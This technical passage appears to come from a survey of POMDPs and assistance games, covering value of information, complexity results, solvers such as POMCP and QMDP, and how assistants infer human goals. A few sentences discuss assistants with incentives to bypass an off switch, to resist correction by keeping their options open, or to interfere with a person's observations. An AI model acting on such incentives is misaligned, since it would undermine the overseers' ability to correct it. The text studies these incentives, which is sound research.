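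The theorem doesn't rank every pair of signals. Suppose that instead of asking, the assistant can watch whether the person reaches for the coffee jar. Someone who wants coffee does so half the time, and someone who wants tea never does. If the assistant serves coffee when it sees the reach and tea otherwise, its alpha vector is (0, 10), compared with (6, 6) for a free answer. The answer has the higher value at p = 0.5 (6 against 5), but watching does at p = 0.2 (8 against 6). Neither signal is a noisy copy of the other, so the better choice depends on the assistant's belief and the rewards.

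Delay complicates the comparison. Renou and Venel describe a decision that recurs in two equally important periods. One source provides nothing in the first period and reveals the state in the second. The other gives a first-period report that is right with probability 7/12, and nothing afterwards. The late source is better whatever the decision is. On average over the two periods, it reveals the state half the time and is blank otherwise. Someone who guesses at random when it is blank is right with probability 3/4, and adding noise can reduce this to 7/12. The comparison is harder if the agent's decisions affect what it learns, because the signals then depend partly on the decision problem.

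Krishnamurthy states a many-step version of the result for POMDPs. If two problems differ only in their observations, and one problem's observations are a noisy copy of the other's, the agent with the clearer observations does at least as well. A related theorem covers an agent that chooses at every step between a rough sensor and an accurate one, where the choice does not affect the hidden state. If the accurate sensor has the lower immediate cost at the current belief, the agent should use it. It need not calculate the effect on later steps, because better information cannot make them worse.

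### What the result assumes

Getting the signal must have no effect except to inform the agent. Asking a question may take time or annoy the person, and if asking changes the hidden state, the agent with the signal and the agent without it no longer face the same problem.

The agent also has to update correctly. Suppose p is 0.7 and the assistant believes that answers are right 80% of the time, but the person actually answers at random. The assistant expects a free answer to raise its reward from 4 to 6. It ends up serving coffee half the time, for an expected reward of 4, and tea half the time, for an expected reward of −4. Its overall expected reward is therefore 0, less than the 4 it would get by ignoring the answer.

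*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) considers rules that systematically distort the Bayesian posterior, such as by always overreacting to evidence. It proves that, of these, only Bayes' rule is strictly Blackwell-monotone, which roughly means that better information always leads to better decisions, judged by the true probabilities. Under some other rules, information always looks useful to the agent itself, just as the random answers did to the assistant. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) finds that if a rule is not essentially Bayesian, ranking signals by noise generally no longer matches any ranking by usefulness.

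The last assumption is that there is only one decision maker and nobody else reacts to what it learns. Jensen's inequality compares values of a single function V. If a person behaves differently because the assistant has learned something, V may change, and then the inequality no longer applies. In two-player games, information can therefore reduce the reward by changing how the players behave.

In the drinks example, the assistant sees the signal, chooses the drink and earns the reward. In the off-switch game, the robot can leave the choice to a human who knows more. The gain from deferring is still a value of information if the human chooses according to the reward the robot is trying to maximise.

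### Two common confusions

V is convex in the belief, but the agent chooses its policy rather than its belief, and the expected reward can have poor local optima as a function of the policy. The convexity of V therefore doesn't provide the guarantee that makes convex optimisation easier, which is that any local minimum is also a global one.

Suppose p = 0.5, and the assistant asks with probability q and otherwise serves a drink at random. If it asks, it obeys the answer with probability u and otherwise serves the other drink. Asking and obeying is worth 5, asking and disobeying is worth −7, and serving at random is worth 0. The expected reward is therefore q · (12u − 7). The best policy is q = 1 and u = 1, which earns 5. But a learner that starts at q = 0 and u = 0.5 can't improve through small changes. Asking more often would lower its reward because it would obey only about half the answers,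 and obeying more often has no effect while it never asks.

Convexity helps with approximation. Krishnamurthy describes a method by Lovejoy that bounds the value function from both sides. Considering only some of the plans gives a lower bound, and drawing straight lines between beliefs whose values are known gives an upper bound. In the drinks example with unlimited questions, the plan of asking once gives a lower bound of 5 at p = 0.5. The two certain beliefs are both worth 10, so the line between them gives an upper bound of 10. The exact value is 5.88.

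Convexity in the belief means that the agent would rather find out the state, if it can do so without losing any reward, than stay uncertain. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that value tends to be low in the middle of the belief space because an uncertain agent can't choose its actions well. Readers may also mistake convexity for a liking for uncertainty, because in economics a person whose utility is convex in money likes to gamble. A POMDP agent maximises expected reward, so it is neutral about risk in the reward itself.

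However, an uncertain belief can have a higher value than a certain one. Suppose that serving tea to someone who wants it earned only 2. With no questions allowed, the assistant's value would be 4 at p = 0.7 but only 2 if it were certain that the person wanted tea, because correctly serving coffee would earn more than correctly serving tea. Learning what the person wants would still help at p = 0.7, raising the expected reward from 4 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6.

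## How hard POMDPs are to solve

Backward induction finds the exact value function of any finite-horizon POMDP, but the number of conditional plans can grow extremely fast. A plan for k + 1 steps consists of an action and a k-step plan for each possible observation. If Γ_k is the set of all k-step plans, then

|Γ_{k+1}| = |A| · |Γ_k|^|Ω|.

With 3 actions and 2 observations, there are 3 plans for one step, 3 × 3² = 27 for two, 3 × 27² = 2,187 for three, 3 × 2,187² = 14,348,907 for four, and more than 600 trillion for five.

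Most of these plans are never best, so an algorithm can discard them as it goes. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun report in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* that with good pruning, the number of alpha vectors often seems to grow exponentially with the horizon, much more slowly than the formula gives. Even so, the exact methods of the 1990s could handle only a few dozen states. Updating a belief is far easier. Robots of the same period did it in real time with a million states.

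Pineau and her co-authors distinguish two reasons POMDPs are hard to solve. The "curse of dimensionality" is that a problem with n states has an (n − 1)-dimensional space of beliefs. The "curse of history" is that the number of possible sequences of actions and observations grows exponentially with the horizon. A problem can have one without the other. The drinks example has only two states, but the number of possible histories still multiplies with each question.

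### Complexity classes

A better algorithm might avoid this growth. Complexity theory studies when that is possible by grouping yes-or-no problems according to the time or memory they need as the input gets longer:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of length n.
- NP contains the problems where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.
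- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.
- NEXP contains the problems where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time. (Finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are among the hardest problems in this class.)

Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. P is known to be smaller than EXP, so an EXP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Nearly all researchers expect P to be smaller than NP and PSPACE too, but nobody has proved it.

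A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance correctly, even with unlimited time and memory.

### The main results

The question in each row below is whether some policy has a value above a given threshold. The input lists every probability and reward explicitly. When the horizon is finite, its number of steps is at most the size of the input.

| Model | What the policy may use | Horizon | Complexity |
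|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | the current state and time | finite | P-complete |
| POMDP without observations | the time | finite | NP-complete |
| POMDP | the latest observation | finite | NP-complete |
| POMDP | the full history | finite | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP | the full history | infinite | undecidable |

The results for MDPs and for POMDPs with full histories come from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987), which left the infinite-horizon case open for POMDPs. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proved that case undecidable for total reward with and without discounting, for average reward, and for the goal of avoiding certain states.

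Madani and colleagues show that approximating the best value is also undecidable for undiscounted objectives, but with a discount factor below 1, an algorithm can calculate the value as precisely as one likes by planning far enough ahead. If the best value differs from the threshold, a precise enough calculation will eventually show it. The algorithm runs forever only when the two are exactly equal, a case that hardly matters to an engineer.

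### How a hidden state can encode a formula

The standard way to prove PSPACE-hardness is to turn a logical formula into a POMDP. Take this formula:

There is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or not x₃).

Each variable is true or false, and each bracket is called a clause. The formula is true, because one can make x₁ true and then give x₃ the same value as x₂.

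In the corresponding POMDP, chance picks one of the three clauses, and the agent does not see which. The agent sets x₁, a coin flip sets x₂, and the agent sees the result before it sets x₃. The agent then receives a reward of 0 if the picked clause is true and −1 if it is false.

Since the agent doesn't know which clause matters, it can be sure of getting 0 only if its choices make every clause true, whichever way the coin lands. The best achievable value is therefore 0 if the formula is true and negative if it is false. An agent that set x₁ and x₃ to true without looking at the coin would fail when the hidden clause was the third and x₂ was false, so its expected reward would be −1/3 × 1/2 = −1/6.

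The hidden state has to record only which clause chance picked, whether that clause is true yet, and which variable comes next, so even a formula with many variables gives a fairly small POMDP. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so a fast algorithm for POMDPs would solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. The task would be easy if the agent could see the clause, because it would need to make only that clause true.

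When the agent sets all the variables itself, it has nothing to observe, and the same construction encodes ordinary satisfiability problems, which are NP-complete. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi note in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) that the simpler of the two hardness proofs from 1987 uses POMDPs of this kind, in which the agent learns nothing about the hidden state. This led them to ask whether planning gets easier when observations are informative.

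### Approximate answers are hard too

In a long formula, the agent may fail on just one clause after one sequence of coin flips. A false formula can then have a value extremely close to 0, so an algorithm with a small error might not distinguish it from a true one. As Golowich and colleagues point out, the 1987 proof therefore rules out only algorithms with exponentially small errors.

Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) closed this gap in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They proved that if rewards are non-negative, a polynomial-time algorithm that always estimates the best value to within any fixed percentage, even 99%, exists only if P = PSPACE. Their proof uses a theorem from the study of interactive proofs to turn any PSPACE problem into a game against chance that the agent either wins almost certainly or loses almost certainly. Even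 a rough estimate of the POMDP's value is then enough to tell the two cases apart and solve the original problem.

Their theorem concerns the value because the policy can be too long to write down. With two possible observations and 50 steps, a table with an action for every history has more than 2 quadrillion entries. Some policies have a much shorter description, such as "ask until one drink is two answers ahead". But Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that not every optimal policy has one, unless two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are equal.

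A policy that depends only on the latest observation is short, but a good one is still hard to find. Lusena and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a policy that is at least as good as the average one.

### What hardness does and does not imply

These worst-case theorems rule out an algorithm that is fast and close to optimal on every POMDP, but Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms achieve both on many problems. The drinks example is a POMDP that one can solve by hand.

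The theorems also depend on how the problem grows. In the previous section's example with γ = 0.9, planning 66 steps ahead is enough however many states there are, so the running time is polynomial in the number of states, actions and observations. The hardness proof for discounted rewards makes the final reward large enough to cancel the discount, so a fixed planning horizon is no longer enough. Even a polynomial running time can be impractical, because with 3 actions and 2 observations there are 6^66, or about 10^51, possible 66-step histories.

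The difficulty also depends on how the problem is written down. A table with a row for every state is impossible when the state includes one of more than 10^400 house plans, as in AssistanceZero, so designers describe the problem with a few variables and rules instead. Lusena and colleagues prove that, for problems described this compactly, even approximating the best policy of a fully observed MDP is EXP-hard.

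### Point-based value iteration

Exact methods compute the best plan at every belief. Point-based value iteration instead chooses a finite set of beliefs, B, and updates as in backward induction, but keeps only the best alpha vector at each belief in B. The number of vectors therefore never exceeds the number of beliefs in B, and each update takes polynomial time.

The accuracy of the result depends on which points B contains. Suppose the assistant in the drinks example may ask at most once, and B contains only p = 0.5. With no questions left, serving coffee and serving tea are equally good at that point, so the algorithm keeps only one of them, say coffee. The assistant would then serve coffee after asking, whatever the answer, so the algorithm estimates the value of asking at −1. If B also contains 0.2 and 0.8, the beliefs that the assistant can reach by asking, the algorithm keeps tea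 at 0.2 and coffee at 0.8. One more update then gives asking its correct value of 5 at p = 0.5. These three points are enough to recover the exact value function.

Pineau and colleagues prove that the error is never more than

(R_max − R_min) · δ / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and δ is the greatest distance from any belief to the nearest point in B. (The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.) If the algorithm uses the vector from a nearby point, it loses at most δ times the largest difference between two vectors. That difference is at most (R_max − R_min) / (1 − γ). The error carries over to earlier steps, but shrinks by a factor of γ each time, and summing these errors gives the second 1 − γ.

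The guarantee can be very weak. With two states, rewards between −10 and 10, γ = 0.9 and a point at every tenth from 0 to 1, δ is 0.1 and the bound is 20 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 200. All values lie between −100 and 100, so the bound gives no information. Lowering it to 1 takes 2,001 points, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of states.

In practice the method does much better than its bound. Pineau and colleagues handled robot tasks with around a thousand states, sometimes using fewer points than states, by focusing on beliefs the robot could reach. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*, by Smith and Simmons, describes a solver that computes lower and upper bounds on the optimal value. The gap between them limits how much reward the solver's policy can lose on the given problem, which is often more useful than a worst-case formula.

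### Monte Carlo tree search

Point-based methods prepare a policy for many beliefs in advance. A program can instead plan only from its current belief, act, and then plan again. The best-known method of this kind is POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010). It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward.

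POMCP builds a search tree whose nodes are histories. Each simulation starts by drawing a hidden state from the current belief. At a history h in the tree, the program chooses the action a with the highest value of

average reward so far after taking a + c · √(log N(h) / N(h, a)),

where N(h) is the number of earlier simulations that passed through h, N(h, a) is the number that then took a, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the program has rarely tried. Once a simulation leaves the tree, it continues with random actions or a simple rule, and its total reward updates the averages along its path. When time runs out, the program takes the action with the highest average.

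It stores the belief as a collection of sample states, called particles. Suppose the assistant in the drinks example has 1,000 particles, half of them "coffee" and half "tea". It asks, and the person says "coffee". It then runs the simulator from randomly chosen particles and keeps only the results in which the simulated person also says "coffee". This happens for 80% of the coffee particles and 20% of the tea particles, so about 80% of the new collection is "coffee", as Bayes' rule requires.

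With a finite number of particles, the true state can disappear from the collection by chance, which has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero. Silver and Veness reduce this risk by randomly changing some particles.

POMCP played well on a version of Battleship with about 10^18 states and a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56. For a finite horizon and a correct belief, its estimates provably converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows. This does not conflict with the hardness results, because the number of simulations needed can be enormous.

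### QMDP

The QMDP method, from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, is much cheaper. It first solves the problem as an MDP, as if the agent could see the state. This gives a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It then averages these values over the belief and picks the action with the highest result:

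Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) · Q(s, a).

QMDP accounts for current uncertainty when choosing an action, but assumes that the uncertainty will vanish after one step. In the drinks example, an assistant that knew the person's preference would always earn 10. The QMDP value of asking is therefore −1 + 10 = 9, regardless of the belief or how reliable the answers are. Serving coffee is worth 20p − 10, which exceeds 9 only when p is above 0.95. Starting from p = 0.5, the assistant asks until one drink is three answers ahead, which gives an expected reward of 4.85. The optimal rule stops when one drink is two answers ahead and gives 5.88.

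This assistant asks questions only because asking delays the choice of drink, and QMDP assumes the uncertainty will be gone by then. If we add a "wait" action that has zero reward and provides no information, QMDP rates it at 0 + 10 = 10, which is better than asking and better than serving either drink unless the assistant is already certain. An uncertain assistant therefore waits. Its belief stays the same, so it keeps waiting and never learns what the person wants or serves a drink.

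Even with a small discount (γ = 0.95), QMDP gives waiting a value of 9.5 and asking a value of 8.5, so an assistant that starts at p = 0.5 still waits forever. QMDP can work well when ordinary activity soon reveals the state, but it is a poor planning method for an assistant that has to decide whether to gather information.

### POMDPs that are easier to solve

Some kinds of structure make near-optimal planning much faster. *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* (Hsu, Lee and Rong, 2007) shows that such planning takes time polynomial in the number of points needed to have one near every belief the agent can reach. That number can be small even when there are many states, which helps explain why point-based methods often succeed on large problems.

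Golowich and colleagues put the condition on the observations instead. They call a POMDP γ-observable if any two beliefs at distance d lead to probability distributions over observations that are at least γ · d apart. (This γ is not the discount factor.) A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise satisfies the condition with γ = 1/2. They prove that, with such observations, the error from a wrong starting belief soon shrinks on average, so the agent needs only a short window of recent actions and observations to act almost optimally.

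For a fixed γ, their algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time, roughly n^(log n). For n = 1,000, with logarithms to base 2, this is about 10^30, compared with 10^301 for 2^n. Neither is practical, but the difference shows that informative observations remove much of the worst-case difficulty. They don't remove all of it, because Golowich and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under a common assumption about how long satisfiability problems take to solve. They also show that giving every pair of states different observations is not enough, since two mixtures of states might still look alike.

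*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces γ-observability with a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. In the drinks example, a guess that follows the person's answer is right with probability 0.8. Every γ-observable POMDP is also decodable, with a ρ that depends on γ. Finding the best ρ takes polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

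If ρ is 0.5, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is about one in a thousand. If the agent knew when it last guessed right, it could ignore everything before that moment. It doesn't know, so the algorithm of Dobson and colleagues keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. For a fixed ρ, the algorithm also runs in quasipolynomial time, but 1/ρ appears in the exponent, so the guarantee is useless when ρ is small.

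This is a serious limitation when the hidden state is a person's goal. For any observation, the probabilities of guessing the different states add up to 1, so ρ is at most the number of observations divided by the number of states. If the assistant sees everything except the goal, this bound becomes the number of actions the person can take divided by the number of goals. With 20 actions and 1,000 goals, ρ is at most 0.02. Observability fails in this case because it requires at least as many observations as states. Both conditions require each observation to be informative about the whole state, but people usually reveal a complicated goal over many actions.

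Problems are also easier when there are very few possible reward functions. Golowich and colleagues note that planning is straightforward when the agent sees the world state and is uncertain only about which of two reward functions applies. Its belief is then a single probability, so a grid of points between 0 and 1 covers it well. The same approach works for three or four reward functions, but the grid grows exponentially with their number.

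### Why study policies nobody can compute?

Most theorems about assistance and shutdown concern optimal policies, and one can often prove something about an optimal policy without finding it. For instance, the proof that free information cannot lower an agent's expected reward applies to every finite POMDP, including those that no computer could ever solve.

Theorems about optimal policies describe incentives. If the best policy in a model bypasses the off switch, as in some of the games of Garber and colleagues, an assistant can earn more reward by bypassing it. An assistant that fails to find this policy may find it with better planning or more training, so limited ability is not a reliable safeguard.

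A theorem about the best policy may not describe what real agents do, because they are not optimal. An assistant using QMDP, for example, waits forever in a problem where an optimal assistant would ask. Trained agents can fail in similar ways. The reward-only agents of Kuo and colleagues gave up reward to get information and then did not consistently use it. An assistant that would defer to a person if it planned perfectly may therefore not defer when it plans badly.

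How much we can infer about an imperfect agent from a theorem depends on how much reward the agent would lose by deviating from the optimal policy. Suppose the assistant in the drinks example may ask only once and p = 0.5. Asking is worth 5 and serving a drink at once is worth 0, so an assistant that asks with probability q earns at most 5q. If its expected reward is within 1 of the optimum, it must ask at least 80% of the time. At p = 0.74, asking is still worth 5, but serving coffee at once is worth 4.8. An assistant that never asks loses only 0.2, so it can be within 1 of the optimum whether or not it asks.

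## Assistance when the human's behaviour is fixed

The simplest way to model an assistant is to treat the person as part of the environment. Suppose the assistant knows π(a | s, g), the probability that a person with goal g takes action a in world state s. To the assistant, the person is then like a machine with one unknown setting, and it faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden part is the goal. If both act at the same time and the assistant takes action a′, the probability of moving from s to s′ under goal g is

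Σ π(a | s, g) · T(s, a, a′, s′), where the sum is over the person's actions a.

The expected reward is the same kind of average. After each step the assistant observes a and s′.

"Fixed" means that the person's policy π stays the same whatever policy the assistant adopts. She can still react to what the assistant does, for example by walking through a door it has opened. She can also remember earlier steps, as long as the state includes her memory. But she doesn't change π when the assistant starts interpreting her actions differently.

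### Hidden-goal MDPs

Fern and colleagues introduced this model in 2007 as the "assistant POMDP". Their later version, the hidden-goal MDP, is a tuple ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩. G is the set of goals, A and A′ are the actions of the person and the assistant, and I_S and I_G are the distributions of the initial state and the goal. The person's policy π can be any function of the current state and goal, including a very bad one.

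Each episode starts with a randomly drawn state and goal. The person and the assistant then take turns, with one action per turn, and either may do nothing. The episode ends when they reach a goal state or run out of time. The assistant tries to maximise the total reward from both players' actions.

If the goal does not affect how the world works, the assistant's belief changes only when the person acts:

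P(g | history, a) = π(a | s, g) · P(g | history) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In one of the tests by Fern and colleagues, the assistant offers shortcuts to a person looking for a folder on a computer. Suppose she wants the 2025 invoices with probability 0.3, the 2026 invoices with probability 0.3 and her photos with probability 0.4. She first has to open either "Invoices" or "Photos", and she picks the right one 90% of the time. If she opens "Invoices", the products of prior and likelihood are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.04, so the probability of the photos falls from 0.4 to 0.07.

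The assistant learned this without acting. Fern and colleagues expect that people's first few actions will often reveal their goals, so that an assistant can do well without planning how to gather information.

### Hard and easy cases

In the worst case, hidden-goal MDPs are not much easier than general POMDPs, even though the goal never changes and the assistant sees everything else. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward over a short horizon is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a deterministic outcome. The same problem is only NP-complete for ordinary POMDPs with deterministic outcomes. Hidden-goal MDPs are harder in this case because the person's policy can be random.

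The proof uses the same idea as the formula example in the previous section. Each clause is a possible goal. The assistant sets some of the variables, and the person sets the others by flipping coins, so her actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, because real people's actions are usually related to their goals.

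The helper-action MDP is a narrower model of assistance. For each action of the person, the assistant has a matching helper action, such as opening the door she is about to reach. If the action is a good one for her goal, she accepts the help and the reward is 1. Otherwise she ignores it and loses nothing. The problem is still PSPACE-complete if the world is random, but the assistant does well by simply offering the help she is most likely to accept, based on the prior probabilities of the goals her actions have not yet ruled out.

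Suppose the person in the folder example never opens the wrong folder. The rule is to offer "Invoices" first, which she accepts with probability 0.6, even though the photos are the likeliest single goal. If she accepts, she refuses the next offer half the time, so the expected number of refusals is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Offering "Photos" first would give 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Each refusal removes at least half of the remaining prior probability. A refusal rules out every goal that the offer would have suited, and the goals that are left all suit the action the person took instead. The goals that are left can't have more probability than the goals that suited the offer, or the rule would have offered the action the person took. They therefore have at most half of the probability. A goal with prior probability q leads to at most log₂(1/q) refusals, so the expected number of refusals is at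 most the entropy of the prior, Σ q · log₂(1/q), which is 1.57 in the folder example.

With 1,000 equally likely goals, the person refuses at most nine times, however long the episode lasts. The guarantee for decodable POMDPs was useless with that many goals. The new guarantee is much better because it assumes that the person is competent, always accepts useful help and is never harmed by useless help.

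| Problem | World | Actions that suit a goal in each state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-goal MDP, expected reward | certain outcomes | no restriction | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper-action MDP, expected reward | random | no restriction | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper-action MDP, most refusals in the worst case | certain outcomes | at most a constant number | NP-complete |
| Helper-action MDP, most refusals in the worst case | certain outcomes | at most one | in P |
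| Helper-action MDP, expected reward | random | at most one | the simple rule is optimal |

### Learning and acting with one policy

As Laidlaw and colleagues note, Shah and colleagues proved in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that once the human's policy is fixed, the assistant can find its best policy by solving a POMDP. Shah and colleagues start from a human decision function, which gives the human's action for each possible θ. The assistant must find the policy with the highest expected reward when θ comes from the prior and the human follows that function.

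Assistance differs from reward learning, in which one module works out what the person wants and another carries it out. Rohin Shah explained the difference on the podcast TalkRL using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, ask Alice when she gets home, and then add the filling. A system with separate modules can't produce this plan, because the module that acts can't take into account what the other will learn later.

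Suppose the right pie earns a reward of 10, the wrong one earns nothing, and each hour until the pie is ready reduces the reward by 1. Making the crust takes an hour, filling and baking the pie takes another hour, and Alice will be home in an hour.

| Plan | Hours | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and start at once | 2 | 10/3 − 2 = 1.3 |
| Wait, ask, then make the whole pie | 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
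| Make the crust, ask, then add the filling | 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

Shah and colleagues also show that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted, two-phase form of assistance, where the system asks its questions first and acts afterwards. An optimal assistant without this restriction can't do worse, because it can still follow any two-phase plan.

An assistant may also hold back when it can't ask questions. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study a case where the person says nothing until some random time and then reveals the whole reward function. They prove that the best policy until then maximises the sum of the average reward over the possible goals and the assistant's ability to achieve whatever goal it is eventually told about.

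Suppose an assistant can shred some old papers. With probability 0.6 the owner wants them gone, and shredding yields a reward of 1 a day from then on. With probability 0.4 she wants to keep them, and shredding yields −1 a day. Leaving them alone yields 0. With γ = 0.9, shredding now has an expected value of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so an assistant that averages the two reward functions would shred them.

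Now let p be the chance each day that the owner reveals what she wants. Once the assistant knows, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because it shreds the papers only if she wants them gone. The value of waiting, W, satisfies

W = 0.9 × [6p + (1 − p) · W], so W = 5.4p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

If p is 0.1, waiting is worth 2.8 and the assistant should leave the papers alone. If p is below 1/18, it should shred them. The assistant is cautious only because it expects to learn more, so its caution disappears if the person is unlikely to speak up soon.

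Turner and colleagues also show that if p is the same at every step, an ordinary MDP gives the best policy for the time before the person speaks. Its reward is a weighted average of the expected reward now and the expected value of knowing the goal from that state on. This MDP is much easier to solve than a POMDP, but only because the assistant can't affect when the person speaks. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment, an agent that tries to keep its own options open may prevent people from correcting it.

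### A person who does not teach

Solving the POMDP gives the best response to one particular human policy, but a different pair of policies may earn more. In the block-building example of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one −1. The prior on θ₁ is 0.25, and the person acts as if she were working alone. When she wants θ₂, the robot always completes it and they earn 2. When she wants θ₁, she places a block at the side, but the robot still assigns θ₂ the higher probability and places a block on top, which cancels her point and leaves a total of 0. The expected reward is therefore 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

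No robot can do better with this person. But if she always placed a block at the side for θ₁ and on top for θ₂, and the robot knew it, they would earn 2 every time. The new rule costs her nothing, since both moves are equally good for θ₂. The POMDP leaves this improvement out because it contains only the assistant's choices. (Finding it means treating the human as a player who may teach.)

What the fixed policy can depend on also matters. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the human looks only at the state and the goal, and they cite earlier work for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead let the best human policy depend on the robot's belief as well. A small example supports including the belief. Suppose that saying "coffee" slightly reduces the reward, and that the coffee machine sometimes fails to start. The person should say it once.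 If the machine then fails, the state and her goal are the same as before, but she has no reason to repeat herself because the robot's belief already reflects what she wants.

If the human is part of the environment, the assistant may find it useful to influence her like any other part. Emmons and colleagues show that the assistant can have an incentive to interfere with observations when the human follows the Boltzmann model, in which she makes mistakes but chooses better actions more often.

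### When the model of the person is wrong

A wrong prior over goals matters less as evidence accumulates, but a wrong π can make the belief worse with every observation. Suppose an assistant starts at p = 0.5 for coffee and watches which shelf the person reaches for each morning. It assumes that someone who wants coffee reaches for the coffee shelf 80% of the time, and someone who wants tea 20% of the time. This person wants tea, but she reaches for the coffee shelf 80% of the time because the mugs are there. After ten mornings, she will typically have reached for it eight times, and the assistant's odds on coffee will be 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. The assistant then serves coffee, expecting a reward of almost 10, and receives −10.

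Smaller errors in the human model may be less dangerous. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study methods that choose the reward parameters under which the observed actions are most likely. They prove that if actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof relies on a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

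Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with constant c, then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true policy and the model, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A better model then guarantees a smaller maximum error. The condition roughly means that an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises can't become more attractive again later. Some simple navigation problems violate it, though many common biases do not.

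Good models of people are hard to build even for a game. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with real people building houses in Minecraft. After ten minutes alone, people had finished 80% of a house. A model trained only to maximise reward finished 99% but was very poor at predicting what people would do next. The best imitation model predicted their actions much better, but its small errors added up and it finished only 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning finished 75% and predicted people almost as well as the best imitation model. Imitation models with a memory of earlier steps predicted people better than those that used only the current state and goal, which is evidence against the memoryless π of the hidden-goal MDP.

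### Putting the biases into the hidden state

If the assistant doesn't know how a person's behaviour departs from the model, it can treat the bias as another hidden quantity. In the mug example, suppose half of all people have the habit of reaching for the coffee shelf 80% of the time, whatever they want. The assistant then has a belief over combinations of drink and habit. After the same ten mornings, it has almost ruled out a tea drinker without the habit. Coffee started with probability 0.5 and tea with the habit started with 0.25, and both explain the observations equally well, so the probability of coffee is 2/3. The alpha vectors in the drinks example showed that the assistant should ask at that belief, instead of confidently serving the wrong drink.

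In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2023) built an assistant of this kind. It gives advice, watches whether the person follows it, and updates a joint belief over rewards and biases. It plans with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search that draws a reward function and a bias at the start of each simulation.

The assistant was tested on simulated people. In one task, a manager who over- or underestimates demand decides how much of each of three products to make. The manager earned 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with the assistant's advice. A system that knew the true reward and made all the decisions itself earned 187.6. In another task, simulated users planned a day trip, and about half of them refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. After 11 interactions, the assistant that inferred whether a user had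 this bias did better than one that assumed nobody had it and one that assumed everybody did.

Including the person's possible biases in the belief makes the problem larger. With 1,000 goals and ten possible biases, the belief covers 10,000 combinations. Behaviour alone may also never be enough to tell these combinations apart. In the mug example, watching for longer can't raise the probability of coffee above 2/3 if the person keeps reaching for the coffee shelf 80% of the time. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Daniel Filan put an extreme case to Shah: someone who pursues a goal perfectly acts exactly like someone with the opposite goal who does everything as badly as possible. Shah agreed that one can't tell them apart without further assumptions.

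The designer also has to decide which biases are possible, and any bias left out gets a prior of zero. The biases may not have to be specified very precisely. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper by Chan, Critch and Dragan, found that wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model greatly harmed reward inference, but knowing the right type of bias often helped a lot even when the assumed strength was wrong. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the model of the person is wrong.

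*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who doesn't yet know what she wants and learns her preferences from the rewards she receives. Her choices depend on what she has tried so far, so the assistant has to track what she has learned as well as what she will eventually prefer.

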